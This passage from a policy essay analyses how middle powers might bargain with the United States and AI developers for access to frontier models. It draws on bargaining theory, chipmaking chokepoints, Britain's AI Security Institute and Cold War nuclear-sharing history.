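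Powell (2006) found the same mechanism at work when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power, as with Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. The supplier might offer the ministry 65 this year, ten more than usual, to close its open-weight programme. Closing it would cut the ministry's fallback from 40 to 10, so next year the ministry could expect only 40 from a new deal. It would gain 10 once and then lose 15 a year. The supplier might sincerely promise not to exploit the closure, but next year it would have a strong incentive to do so.

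A ministry that wants an early promise should therefore work out what the promise is worth. Keeping the second-year terms at 55 instead of 45 saves it 10, but if the promise has only an even chance of holding, the expected saving is 5. A supplier that foresees its own rise will want at least that much in return, so the ministry gains only if it can offer something worth more to the supplier than it costs to provide. Suppose a data centre site with an electricity connection costs the ministry 2 to provide and is worth 8 to the supplier today. Exchanging the site for the promise leaves each side 3 better off. The best time to make that exchange is while the supplier still needs the site, as Britain learned when its early lead in atomic research disappeared.

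Several easy renewals of access are weak evidence that the next one will be easy. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, explain that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state wants to keep the peace so that its relative power can grow. A supplier that expects to get stronger has a similar reason to renew access on friendly terms each year while avoiding long commitments.

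Forethought's post proposes an extreme remedy for late-stage bargaining, giving allies kill switches to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. In the example, this would raise the stronger side's loss from breaking its promise far above 10. It would also give that side a strong reason to refuse the deal or disable the switches, so it is hard to see how allies could obtain them without leverage they don't have.

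### Investments that weaken the buyer

A partner can also lose bargaining power through its own spending. If the ministry rebuilds its record system around one supplier's model, the new software may be nearly useless with any other. Once one side has made an investment that pays off only with a particular partner, that partner can demand better terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose the rebuilding costs 12 and raises the total value of the deal from 120 to 140. The ministry's fallback also drops from 40 to 30, because its staff stop maintaining the old system. The surplus becomes 60 and the ministry gets 60 from the deal, but after paying for the rebuilding it has only 48, compared with 55 before. The supplier's share rises from 65 to 80. The investment leaves the two sides together 8 better off, but the ministry would be right to refuse to rebuild unless the supplier agreed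 in advance to share the cost or limit its later demands.

Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes how a Latin American country could become dependent on foreign AI. The country might use a foreign cloud company's AI to run its power grid, ports or soy supply chain more efficiently and with lower emissions. Its data and decisions would then sit in systems under foreign jurisdiction, and a diplomatic dispute could interrupt updates and affect food exports. These examples are hypothetical, but even a friendly supplier can raise its price when a customer would lose too much by leaving.

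Some such investments can still make sense. Chatham House, the London think tank, notes that aligning with one superpower gives a state advanced technology quickly and without the full cost of innovation. It thinks alignment can be the most rational choice for states with acute security threats or limited technical capacity. In the example, if rebuilding raised the total to 180 instead of 140, the ministry would have 68 after paying for it, well above the 55 it started with. It would still be more exposed to a change in the supplier's priorities, so it should account for the risk of being cut off before deciding.

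Hold-up can also work in the customer's favour if the supplier makes the investment. Leicht proposes that allies offer American cloud companies cheap or guaranteed electricity for new data centres. In return, the companies would sign an access guarantee, an enforceable promise of continued supply. If they broke it, the host could cut the power and leave them with expensive buildings they could not use.

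The companies would see this danger too, because the host could raise the price of electricity once a data centre is built. Investors will therefore want protection of their own. Leicht accepts that the incentive must match their risk, and he is optimistic that the rush to build will leave room for a bargain. A harder problem is that the US government can overrule a company's promise with an order like the one in June 2026. Leicht expects angry technology companies to lobby against such an order, which might end it sooner.

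### Carnegie's four scenarios

Many of these numbers depend on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Winter-Levy and colleagues sort the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the frontier premium, which is the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheaper or open alternatives. They call the four resulting scenarios Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

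In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. More compute brings dramatic improvements, and developers learn to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips and increasingly restricts access to the best models. The premium could grow considerably. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag would be thirteen to fourteen months, rather than six to seven, if its developers could not follow American work.

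The other three names fit the remaining combinations easily. The table below applies the invented numbers for the health ministry to each, at the ministry's next negotiation. It keeps the deal's total at 120, uses Nash's formula and leaves out the risk of cut-off.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Ministry's fallback | Supplier's fallback | Ministry's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | 60 | 50 | 65 |
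| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | 60 if kept current, 40 if not | 50 | 65 or 55 |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | 40 | 70 | 45 |

If progress is slow and the premium is small, the ministry bargains from a strong position and should spend most of its effort on using AI well. If progress is fast and the premium stays small, good alternatives keep appearing, but each downloaded model soon loses its value. The ministry then needs engineers and compute to keep replacing its fallback model, and it may have to bargain for the compute.

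With a large premium and slow progress, the ministry's position is weaker but stable. It has time to negotiate its place among the favoured customers, and the supplier is less likely to find this year's promises burdensome next year. In Chokepoint World, the ministry's fallback is weak and the supplier's is improving, so the commitment problem is at its worst. Bargaining early is most valuable there, but early promises are also the least trustworthy.

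Winter-Levy and colleagues warn that the two variables are not fully independent and that the world may move from one scenario to another. They recommend strategies that work in several scenarios, especially leverage at supply-chain chokepoints, which they consider most valuable where the danger is greatest. The formula supports this ranking. In Chokepoint World, if the ministry's country could withhold something that cut the supplier's fallback from 70 to 30, the ministry's result would rise from 45 to 65. This assumes that the supplier would not retaliate, which is a large assumption when the supplier is so much stronger.

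### What the models leave out

Domestic politics can split the supplier's side into parties with different fallbacks. In June 2026 Anthropic wanted to keep selling and the Commerce Department wanted it to stop. A company may value no deal at 50 because it would lose revenue, while an official may value no deal at 90 because a dangerous capability would stay at home. The ministry's fallback is 40, so if the official's is above 80, no division of the 120 can satisfy both. Paying the company more would not help, so the ministry would need to change the deal itself, for example by offering better security.

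US officials may also count what they could gain in unrelated disputes. Leicht describes how the Trump administration links issues, using the threat of withholding intelligence to break deadlocks over trade. A partner that calculates only the value of AI access could then misjudge both how much is at stake and what it will be asked to concede.

Competition between suppliers strengthens the customer's position. Suppose two developers offer equally good models and each would get 50 without a deal. They will bid against each other until the winner keeps little more than 50, so the ministry could get almost 70. Competition lowers the price but doesn't secure access, because Washington can still restrict both developers.

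Each side can also misjudge the other's resolve, which is the first of Fearon's explanations for war. If the supplier believes the ministry's fallback is worth 40, it may offer 55 and treat a refusal as a bluff. If the fallback is really worth 60, the ministry will walk away, and the two sides will lose a surplus of 10. Announcing the true figure would not convince the supplier, because a ministry with a fallback of 40 would also claim 60. Switching some hospitals to the open model for a month would be more convincing, because a ministry with a poor fallback would find it painful.

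The inputs that are hardest to measure are often the most important. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that it is difficult to estimate when and how new AI capabilities will appear, and that most of the expertise needed to assess them is inside the frontier laboratories. The customer may therefore know less than the supplier about what it is buying. There is also no agreed price for protecting a hospital from a cyberattack, or for a country's ability to say no to a larger ally.

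A negotiator who lacks exact estimates can use ranges. Suppose a deal is worth 120 in total, and the two sides would split equally whatever it adds to their combined fallbacks. The ministry puts its own fallback between 20 and 60 and the supplier's between 40 and 70. If a deal is possible, the ministry could then get anywhere from 35 to 70. A trial shutdown might narrow the estimate of its own fallback to between 35 and 45, which would narrow its result to between 42.5 and 62.5. Three-quarters of the remaining uncertainty would come from the supplier's fallback, so the ministry would learn more by studying what the supplier needs than by running another trial shutdown.

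## Finding what the supplier needs

A dependent partner needs a second inventory, of what it provides or could provide to the supplier, to see whether it can weaken the supplier's fallback. A middle power dealing with the United States might list chipmaking machines, memory chips, materials, energy and data-centre sites, capital, customers, regulation, talent, skill in testing models, military bases and diplomatic support.

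Most of these assets are worth something in a trade, but far fewer would work as a threat. To tell which, the partner can ask four questions about each asset, and a bad answer to any one of them can spoil the threat. How much would losing the asset hurt the supplier? How soon could the supplier replace it? How much would withholding it hurt the owner? Can the supplier override or punish a refusal?

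The partner should also ask whether losing an asset would hurt the developer or the government that can overrule it. An asset that the Pentagon needs may give the partner more leverage than a larger one that matters only to a company.

The entries below are rough judgements for an American ally.

| Asset | Harm to the American side | Time to replace | Cost to the owner | Override or punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
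| Lithography machines | Severe, but slow to appear | Many years | High | American parts, tariffs, security ties |
| High-bandwidth memory | Severe within months | Years | Very high | Licences for factories in China, security ties |
| Chipmaking materials | Severe once stocks run out | Months to years | Moderate | Tariffs, security ties |
| Energy and sites | Delays for developers | Months to years | Lost investment | Building elsewhere |
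| Capital | Small while other investors are willing | Weeks to months | Lost returns | Limits on foreign investment |
| Customers | Lost revenue for developers | Short while compute is scarce | Loss of the AI itself | Tariffs |
| Regulation | Higher costs or a lost market | Developers can leave the market | Late or missing products | Tariffs |
| Talent | Slower research | Years for rare skills | Limits on citizens' freedom to move | Higher pay, easier visas |
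| Testing skill | Flaws that nobody finds | Months to years | Loss of early sight of models | Refusing access |
| Military bases | Depends on the location | Years | Weaker defence | Withholding arms or troops |
| Diplomatic support | Small for one state, larger for many | Varies | A strained alliance | Exclusion from US-led groups |

Sites, capital and customers matter mainly to companies. Tom Davidson, in a post for Forethought, suggests that middle powers exchange all three for promises of access by hosting data centres, buying large stakes in developers once they list their shares, and using frontier AI so widely that cutting them off becomes expensive. He adds that foreign data centres would strengthen developers against their own government. These are good things to offer, as Gulf investors have found, but a developer short of compute can do without any one of them.

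A large market also protects its regulators less than it used to. Leicht observes that the size of the European economy long made technology companies accept costly rules, but that this has recently started to fail. In June 2025 President Trump punished Canada for a tax on large technology companies by breaking off trade talks, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later.

Military bases have a better record as leverage. Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey in February 1975, after its invasion of Cyprus. That July Turkey halted operations at most US installations on its soil, including posts that monitored the Soviet Union. Congress eased the embargo within months and lifted it in 1978, and the bases reopened. The Pentagon could not quickly replace them. Turkey also had the support of President Ford, who had opposed the embargo from the start.

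Diplomatic support takes little effort to offer, so a government can easily give it away without getting anything in return. Brookings counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica and 29 founding members of the rival Chinese-led organisation, so the United States and China are both clearly recruiting countries. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 while it was still seeking access to Mythos, so even if it had asked for access in return, it signed before receiving it.

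### ASML's machines and their American parts

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI processors, depends on these machines, as do the memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

Losing the supply of new machines would hurt the United States badly but slowly. Installed machines would keep making chips and data centres would keep running, but a shortage would build up over several years as chipmakers failed to expand. ASML could do damage sooner by withdrawing the engineers and spare parts that keep existing machines working. Either way, the Dutch government could not limit the harm to Americans. If it cut off only factories in the United States, Nvidia could still get chips from Taiwan. If it cut off TSMC too, it would hurt Taiwan first and then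 everyone who buys advanced chips, including Europeans.

If the Netherlands refused to supply ASML's EUV machines, no rival could replace them soon. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019. But a refusal would be expensive for the Netherlands. ASML's sales were about €28 billion in 2024, mostly to a few large customers, and any of them that stopped trusting the company would have reason to fund a competitor.

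The Dutch position is weakest on the last question, about override and punishment. ASML makes the EUV light source in San Diego, at Cymer, which it bought in 2013, and builds other modules in Connecticut. If the Dutch stopped exporting finished machines, Washington could block exports of these parts, and ASML could not complete new machines. The United States would suffer as well, but the Dutch would no longer control when the dispute ended.

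US export controls can also apply to machines assembled in the Netherlands. They cover a foreign product if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can also cover a product with no American parts if its maker used certain American technology or software.

These rules let Washington forbid a sale to China, although they don't let it force ASML to sell to an American customer. They therefore do little against a simple Dutch refusal to sell, but they undermine a threat to sell the machines to China instead.

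The US government has used both law and persuasion. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Commerce Department had checked whether it could block the sale itself and found that it could not, because the machine's American content was below 25 per cent. At that point the US still needed the Dutch government to stop the sale, so it had to lobby.

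In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. From that September ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion machines, which use an older technology than EUV. A month later the Commerce Department extended its export controls to some still older models bound for advanced Chinese factories if they had any American content. The Dutch took over the licensing of those models in 2024. When the department widened its foreign-product rule that December, it exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which by then had similar controls.

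guywj, who writes the newsletter *The Future's Not Set*, concludes that ASML provided almost no leverage in practice and invited more American pressure. He attributes this to "escalation dominance", meaning that Washington could always apply more pressure through security, finance or trade.

That is mostly right, but the record covers only a dispute over whether the Dutch could keep selling to China. They never threatened to withhold machines from American customers or asked for AI access in return. They also kept selling immersion machines to China for years after the EUV licence lapsed, and they kept their own licensing system. Having ASML gave the Netherlands time and some say over the rules, though less than a monopoly might suggest.

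### Korean memory and Japanese materials

Withholding high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor, would have an effect sooner than withholding lithography machines. Nvidia needs this memory for its AI processors, so a stoppage would delay deliveries once stocks ran out. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the world's supply. Micron, an American company, makes most of the rest, but it would need years to build enough factories to replace their output.

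South Korea would lose heavily from a refusal, because semiconductors are its largest export. Unlike the Netherlands, it is also exposed through Samsung and SK Hynix, which run large factories in China that need American equipment. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end the companies' standing permission to import that equipment. It later granted annual licences instead, so Washington can now reconsider the permission every year. About 28,500 American troops also help defend South Korea against the North.

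Japanese companies dominate the supply of several chipmaking materials, including photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. Photoresist spoils within months, so chipmakers cannot stockpile years of it. Its makers depend less on American parts than ASML does, and the US government cannot obtain the recipe by issuing an order.

In 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chemicals to South Korea. Korean factories kept running while domestic producers expanded, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. These materials are less subject to American control than lithography is, but they are easier to replace once a rich customer has a reason to try. They may be more useful offered in a supply agreement than withheld, as when uranium from the Belgian Congo helped Belgium win a promise of nuclear access in 1944.

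### What China's rare-earth controls won

China's export controls on rare earths are the clearest recent evidence that a chokepoint can change American policy. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of cars, missiles and industrial motors. On 4 April 2025, after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of these metals, and magnets containing them. Shortages appeared within weeks, and in May Ford shut a Chicago car plant for a week.

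That month the two governments agreed a truce. The United States cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 per cent, and China made a similar cut. When China was still slow to issue licences, the United States restricted exports of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restrictions in July after China promised to speed up approvals. Brookings recounts that the United States also reversed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chips. Commerce Secretary Lutnick publicly linked that reversal to the magnet deal, although Nvidia had also been lobbying for the reversal.

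On 9 October Beijing added more metals to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American law does with foreign-made chips. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later both sides backed down for a year. China suspended the October controls, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones. Washington also halved a separate 20 per cent tariff.

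These were real concessions, but most undid measures Washington had adopted that same year. China did not win access to Nvidia's most advanced chips in the 2025 truces, and it gave the United States a reason to find other rare-earth suppliers. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

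An ally could not simply copy this. China does not rely on American troops or intelligence, so Washington had mainly economic means of punishing it, and Beijing could answer each tariff with one of its own. American companies also had little control over Chinese refining, whereas ASML cannot finish a machine without its plants in California and Connecticut. An ally also usually wants continuing access, and even after a public settlement, American officials could slow its licences or offer it older models. The ally would then have to decide whether each delay justified another confrontation.

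Turkey's experience in the 1970s suggests that an ally can still succeed by withholding an asset if the asset is hard to replace and part of the American government wants a settlement. But Turkey waited three years, and a customer that waited that long for a frontier model would be several generations behind.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Skill in testing models is a different kind of asset, because using it requires the supplier's cooperation. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023 to examine advanced models. The institute has over a hundred technical staff, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech Narayan gave as Britain's AI minister. Some came from OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which describes four experts trying to trick a chatbot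 into giving instructions for making anthrax.

The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It relies on developers' goodwill and has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Institutes in several other countries and independent evaluators in the United States use Inspect, its free software for running such tests. When the institute showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, other governments asked to learn from its work, according to Liz Kendall, then technology secretary (*UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, ARY News, 2026).

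This access shrank on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but not to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials worried about a protectionist shift among American companies. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release only the week before. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter from that month in which the institute explained that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

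On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

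British ministers were already lobbying. Narayan later described talks with the US government and the developers, including at a gathering hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly in New York. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

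Narayan announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all of them and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The September reports named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that received the request, so access to a Google model is weak evidence of whether it has ended.

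Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. By then, the institute had been waiting at least 40 days for Mythos 5.1. The reversal may also be fragile. Asked how long it would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

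The institute's skill probably helped. The American government's testing body receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. American officials who want to find a model's flaws therefore have something to gain from British testers. Developers evidently value the relationship too. Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to give a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in computing credits and other support, including trusted access to models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*.

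But no American official has publicly attributed the reversal to the institute's skill. Narayan credited conversations between ministers and technology executives. Washington's attitude to AI safety was also softening, and two days before the Telegraph's report a new White House task force said developers must report security incidents. The White House had only asked for a delay in the first place, so it gave up little by dropping the request. Evidence that the United States had readmitted Britain while still excluding less skilled foreign testers would make the case for leverage much stronger.

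Judged by the four questions, Britain gains something by offering the institute's work but almost nothing by threatening to withhold it. If the institute refused to test American models, it would lose early access to them, and the developers would turn to American evaluators. Britain can't take back Inspect, because the institute has already published it. The supplier can also prevent the institute from testing a model by withholding it, as happened in September. Britain's skill in testing probably explains why it had early access, and it gave ministers a good argument for restoring that access. The evidence does not show that Britain could have penalised Washington for refusing.

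Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access, partly by researching ways to verify AI systems and trace what AI agents do. That work would still have some value if access were interrupted again. The government has chosen to give the institute an extra 120 million. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports this amount in euros, but it appears to be in pounds.

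### Whether to threaten

Davidson argues for explicit threats in his Forethought post because he thinks an ally with no alternative can only plead. He argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China, so they should insist on frontier access in return for their help. If Washington refuses, they should be willing to turn to China, and ultimately to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment instead. He concedes that this is well outside what governments would now consider, but expects opinion to change as they see what AI means for their security.

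Leicht also wants to bargain with bottlenecks, but he puts more weight on trade. He expects AI to multiply whatever industrial capacity a country already has. If AI tripled the output of every factory, an ally with 40 units of capacity would add 120 units of output to the American side, and would matter more in a close contest with China. Germany and Japan could offer factories ready to use AI, and the Netherlands closer cooperation on chip supply.

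In an Economist article that guywj summarises, Judith Dada proposes combining ASML's machines and Korean memory with Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Each asset is fragile on its own, but a group might better withstand American retaliation.

Brookings opposes using such goods as pressure and expects the United States to react even to a carefully framed joint effort. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security ties to discourage members, or turn to Section 232, the law that lets a president impose tariffs on national-security grounds. Brookings would rather make the mutual dependence more visible, so that both sides have a reason for restraint.

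ASML's history supports the warning about retaliation, since Washington had many ways to press the Dutch. But Washington pressed them even though they had not threatened American customers. The rare-earth dispute supports Davidson's view that Washington responds to real shortages, though China could absorb punishment that few allies could. Britain regained at least some access by lobbying, and the published accounts mention no British threat. Britain's case fits the views of Leicht and Brookings better, but the concession was small.

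Another weakness of Davidson's plan to sell to China is that American export rules could block sales by ASML and Korean memory makers, and threatening such sales would confirm Washington's fear of leakage. Threatening only to slow supplies to American companies would be legally simpler and less alarming.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the stakes. The Netherlands would lose far more than it could gain by stopping EUV exports in response to 19 days without Fable 5, so nobody would believe the threat. Davidson is considering a country permanently excluded from systems it needs to defend itself. The losses from refusing to supply chipmaking machines might look small by comparison, and the threat would be much easier to believe.

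For now, an ally does better to offer secure supply in exchange for secure access, while preparing to withhold something if the access ends. China's April controls required licences instead of banning exports, which let Beijing speed up or slow down approvals during the talks. An ally that wants the same flexibility needs the legal power to require export licences before a dispute begins, because passing such a law during one would itself look like a threat.

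## Building a capability to win access: Britain, France and China

A dependent partner can also try to build the technology itself. Many argue that this wins access as well as independence, because a supplier gains little by withholding what its partner can already make. A working capability leaves the partner better off if no deal is reached. It may also raise the total value of a deal, if the partner has results worth exchanging. Britain, France and China all built nuclear weapons while seeking help from a larger ally, and help came at a very different stage in each case.

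### Britain loses its lead

Britain was the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb. In July 1941 a group of scientists called the Maud Committee explained how to make one from uranium, and by September Churchill and his chiefs of staff had accepted its advice. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes American research as less urgent and less coherent. Roosevelt's science advisers at first wondered whether to continue it.

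When Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, the British were unenthusiastic. They thought they were ahead in the science, and Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell had already warned against asking the Americans to do the work. He wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

Britain's lead in atomic bomb research lasted about a year. The Maud scientists had thought a bomb might be ready by the end of 1943, but by mid-1942 Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that the early research was "a dwindling asset" and advised merging with the American project while Britain still had something to contribute. By then the Americans needed a partner much less.

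Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in June 1942 to share information without restriction. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), they never wrote the agreement down, so the Americans running the project could be unaware of it or pretend to be. In January 1943 American officials limited the exchange to information that the recipient could use in the current war. Britain had no plants under construction, so the rule shut it out of most of the industrial work. Churchill complained in a February telegram, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), that the US War Department still expected to hear about British experiments.

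### The Quebec Agreement and the uranium

Britain regained some access under the *Quebec Agreement*, signed on 19 August 1943. Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, and agreed not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without the other's consent.

A Combined Policy Committee supervised the exchange. Its members and their technical advisers could discuss every part of the project, and scientists could share research with counterparts working on the same part. The committee had to approve separate arrangements for sharing information about large plants. Churchill also gave up any post-war industrial or commercial advantage beyond what the president considered fair. American officials had suspected Britain of wanting the information for its own industry, so this concession removed one of their main reasons for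 refusing to share it.

The 1943 Quebec Agreement only loosely fits the idea that capability wins access. Britain had no bomb and no plant to make the material for one, but it had scientists the Americans could use, and about twenty of them went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Britain might have had an equal share in a joint project in 1941, but in 1943 it joined an American project on terms that let the US president decide what commercial benefits it would get.

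Britain could also help with uranium. The richest known mine was in the Belgian Congo, and British investors held about 30 per cent of the company that owned it. In June 1944 the British and American governments set up a joint body to buy ore. That September the Belgian government in exile gave them first claim on the Congo's uranium, in return for a share in any later commercial use of atomic energy.

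The same month, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) recorded in *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* that "full collaboration" should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this promise, according to Brown, and it had no effect after his death.

### The McMahon Act and the 1948 exchange

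In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what it meant. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. American negotiators then questioned whether they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack.

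Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had given up its own projects during the war and was entitled to help restarting them. Truman replied that the memorandum covered basic science and did not oblige the United States to provide plant designs. Britain's attempt to build a capability had made the United States less willing to share.

The McMahon Act of August 1946 put the American atomic programme under civilian control and made it a crime to communicate "restricted data" on atomic energy, which included civilian as well as military information. The maximum penalty was death. Congress passed the act largely unaware of the Quebec Agreement, and its atomic energy committee did not learn until 1947 that the agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb.

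That January a small group of British ministers secretly approved a national weapons programme. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. The main economic ministers were not at the meeting.

Uranium gave Britain more leverage than its reactor plans did. Since July 1946 Britain and the United States had split new ore equally, so stocks accumulated in Britain while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 Washington decided to reopen talks. According to Arneson, it wanted the British stockpile, a larger share of the Congo's output and an end to the wartime agreements.

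The United States got most of this on 7 January 1948, in an understanding called the *modus vivendi*. Britain gave up the Quebec Agreement, including its veto, and most of the available ore began going to the United States. In return, the two sides agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. State Department lawyers treated the understanding as an informal, interim arrangement that did not require the Senate's approval. The McMahon Act still applied, so American officials shared less than Britain wanted.

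Britain had given up assets immediately in return for information that the United States could provide slowly or not at all. Britain might not have kept the veto for long once Congress knew about it, and it needed American economic aid. But the ore was already in Britain, and the British could have released it in stages as information arrived.

### Why Washington shared weapon designs in 1958

After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, Britain pressed the United States for complete collaboration. The United States no longer had a monopoly to protect, but it already had what it wanted from the 1948 understanding. The small chance of a joint programme ended in February 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme who had worked at Los Alamos, was exposed for passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Technical skill does not help a country much if its ally thinks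 it leaks secrets, and an AI developer would have the same concern before sharing a model's weights.

Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, but a working weapon was not enough to win access to American designs. Britain waited almost six years for them, partly because the frontier had moved. A month after the British test, the United States exploded a thermonuclear device, a far more powerful kind of weapon that uses nuclear fusion. Britain had matched what the Americans could do in 1945, which gave the Americans little reason to trade.

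President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, thought the McMahon Act was too strict towards allies. His adviser Lewis Strauss was less keen to share. In 1954 Congress amended the act to give allies some information for military planning, but no weapon designs. That July Churchill recommended that Britain build a hydrogen bomb.

Britain gained more clearly from its bombers. In the summer of 1956, as they came into service with atomic weapons, the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans with the Royal Air Force. The two allies were planning separate nuclear attacks and needed to coordinate them. Britain had not had this information before, although American bombers had used British bases since 1948.

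The Suez crisis interrupted these talks a few months later, when the United States opposed the British and French attack on Egypt. The crisis also brought down the British government, and Harold Macmillan, a wartime friend of Eisenhower, became prime minister. The two men began repairing relations early in 1957.

Eisenhower agreed to closer scientific collaboration with Britain before Britain had successfully tested a megaton weapon, which complicates the view, common among historians, that British thermonuclear tests changed American policy. In May 1957 Britain tested its first thermonuclear design and called it a success, though the explosion was far smaller than a megaton. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which suggested that its missiles could soon reach American cities. Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower within a week to propose pooling their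 efforts. By 25 October Eisenhower had agreed to encourage closer collaboration between scientists and to seek a change in the law. Britain's first successful megaton test came on 8 November.

That success therefore cannot explain Eisenhower's decision, and Sputnik better explains the timing. The May tests might still have helped by showing that Britain was close. Capability mattered more when Congress decided which allies would benefit. Its July 1958 amendment allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with a country that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The responsible committee explained that a country needed its own laboratories, factories and test site, and that testing a few bombs would not be enough. Britain was the only ally that met this standard.

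The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. It let them exchange classified information on weapon design and let Britain buy a reactor for a nuclear submarine. A 1959 amendment added nuclear materials and non-nuclear weapon parts. When American scientists compared designs with their British counterparts later in 1958, they saw that Britain had worked out the main principles for itself, which made a fuller exchange easier.

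Britain soon used American warhead designs, and from 1962 it tested its weapons in Nevada. It kept control over when to fire them, but it came to depend on the United States for missiles too, as the dispute over Skybolt and Polaris showed. Britain had built its own weapons to win access to American technology, and it then relied on that access instead of developing much of the next generation itself.

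### France waits ten years for American help

French governments decided in the mid-1950s to develop nuclear weapons, partly to rely less on American protection. Eisenhower was willing to share weapons technology with France too, but the law prevented it. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and others preferred to "drag their feet". So Eisenhower's goodwill doesn't explain why only Britain received designs in 1958.

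France tested its first bomb in February 1960, but the United States continued to refuse it nuclear assistance. American officials were in dispute with Paris over how to organise the Western alliance, and they worried that a French force could start a European arms race or even trigger a nuclear war. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) quotes a letter in which President Kennedy warned Macmillan that aid to France would make the Germans much more likely to want their own nuclear weapons. The United States did offer France Polaris missiles, which President de Gaulle turned down, but its policy otherwise hardened. In 1964 the Johnson administration formally ruled out assistance to the French nuclear force.

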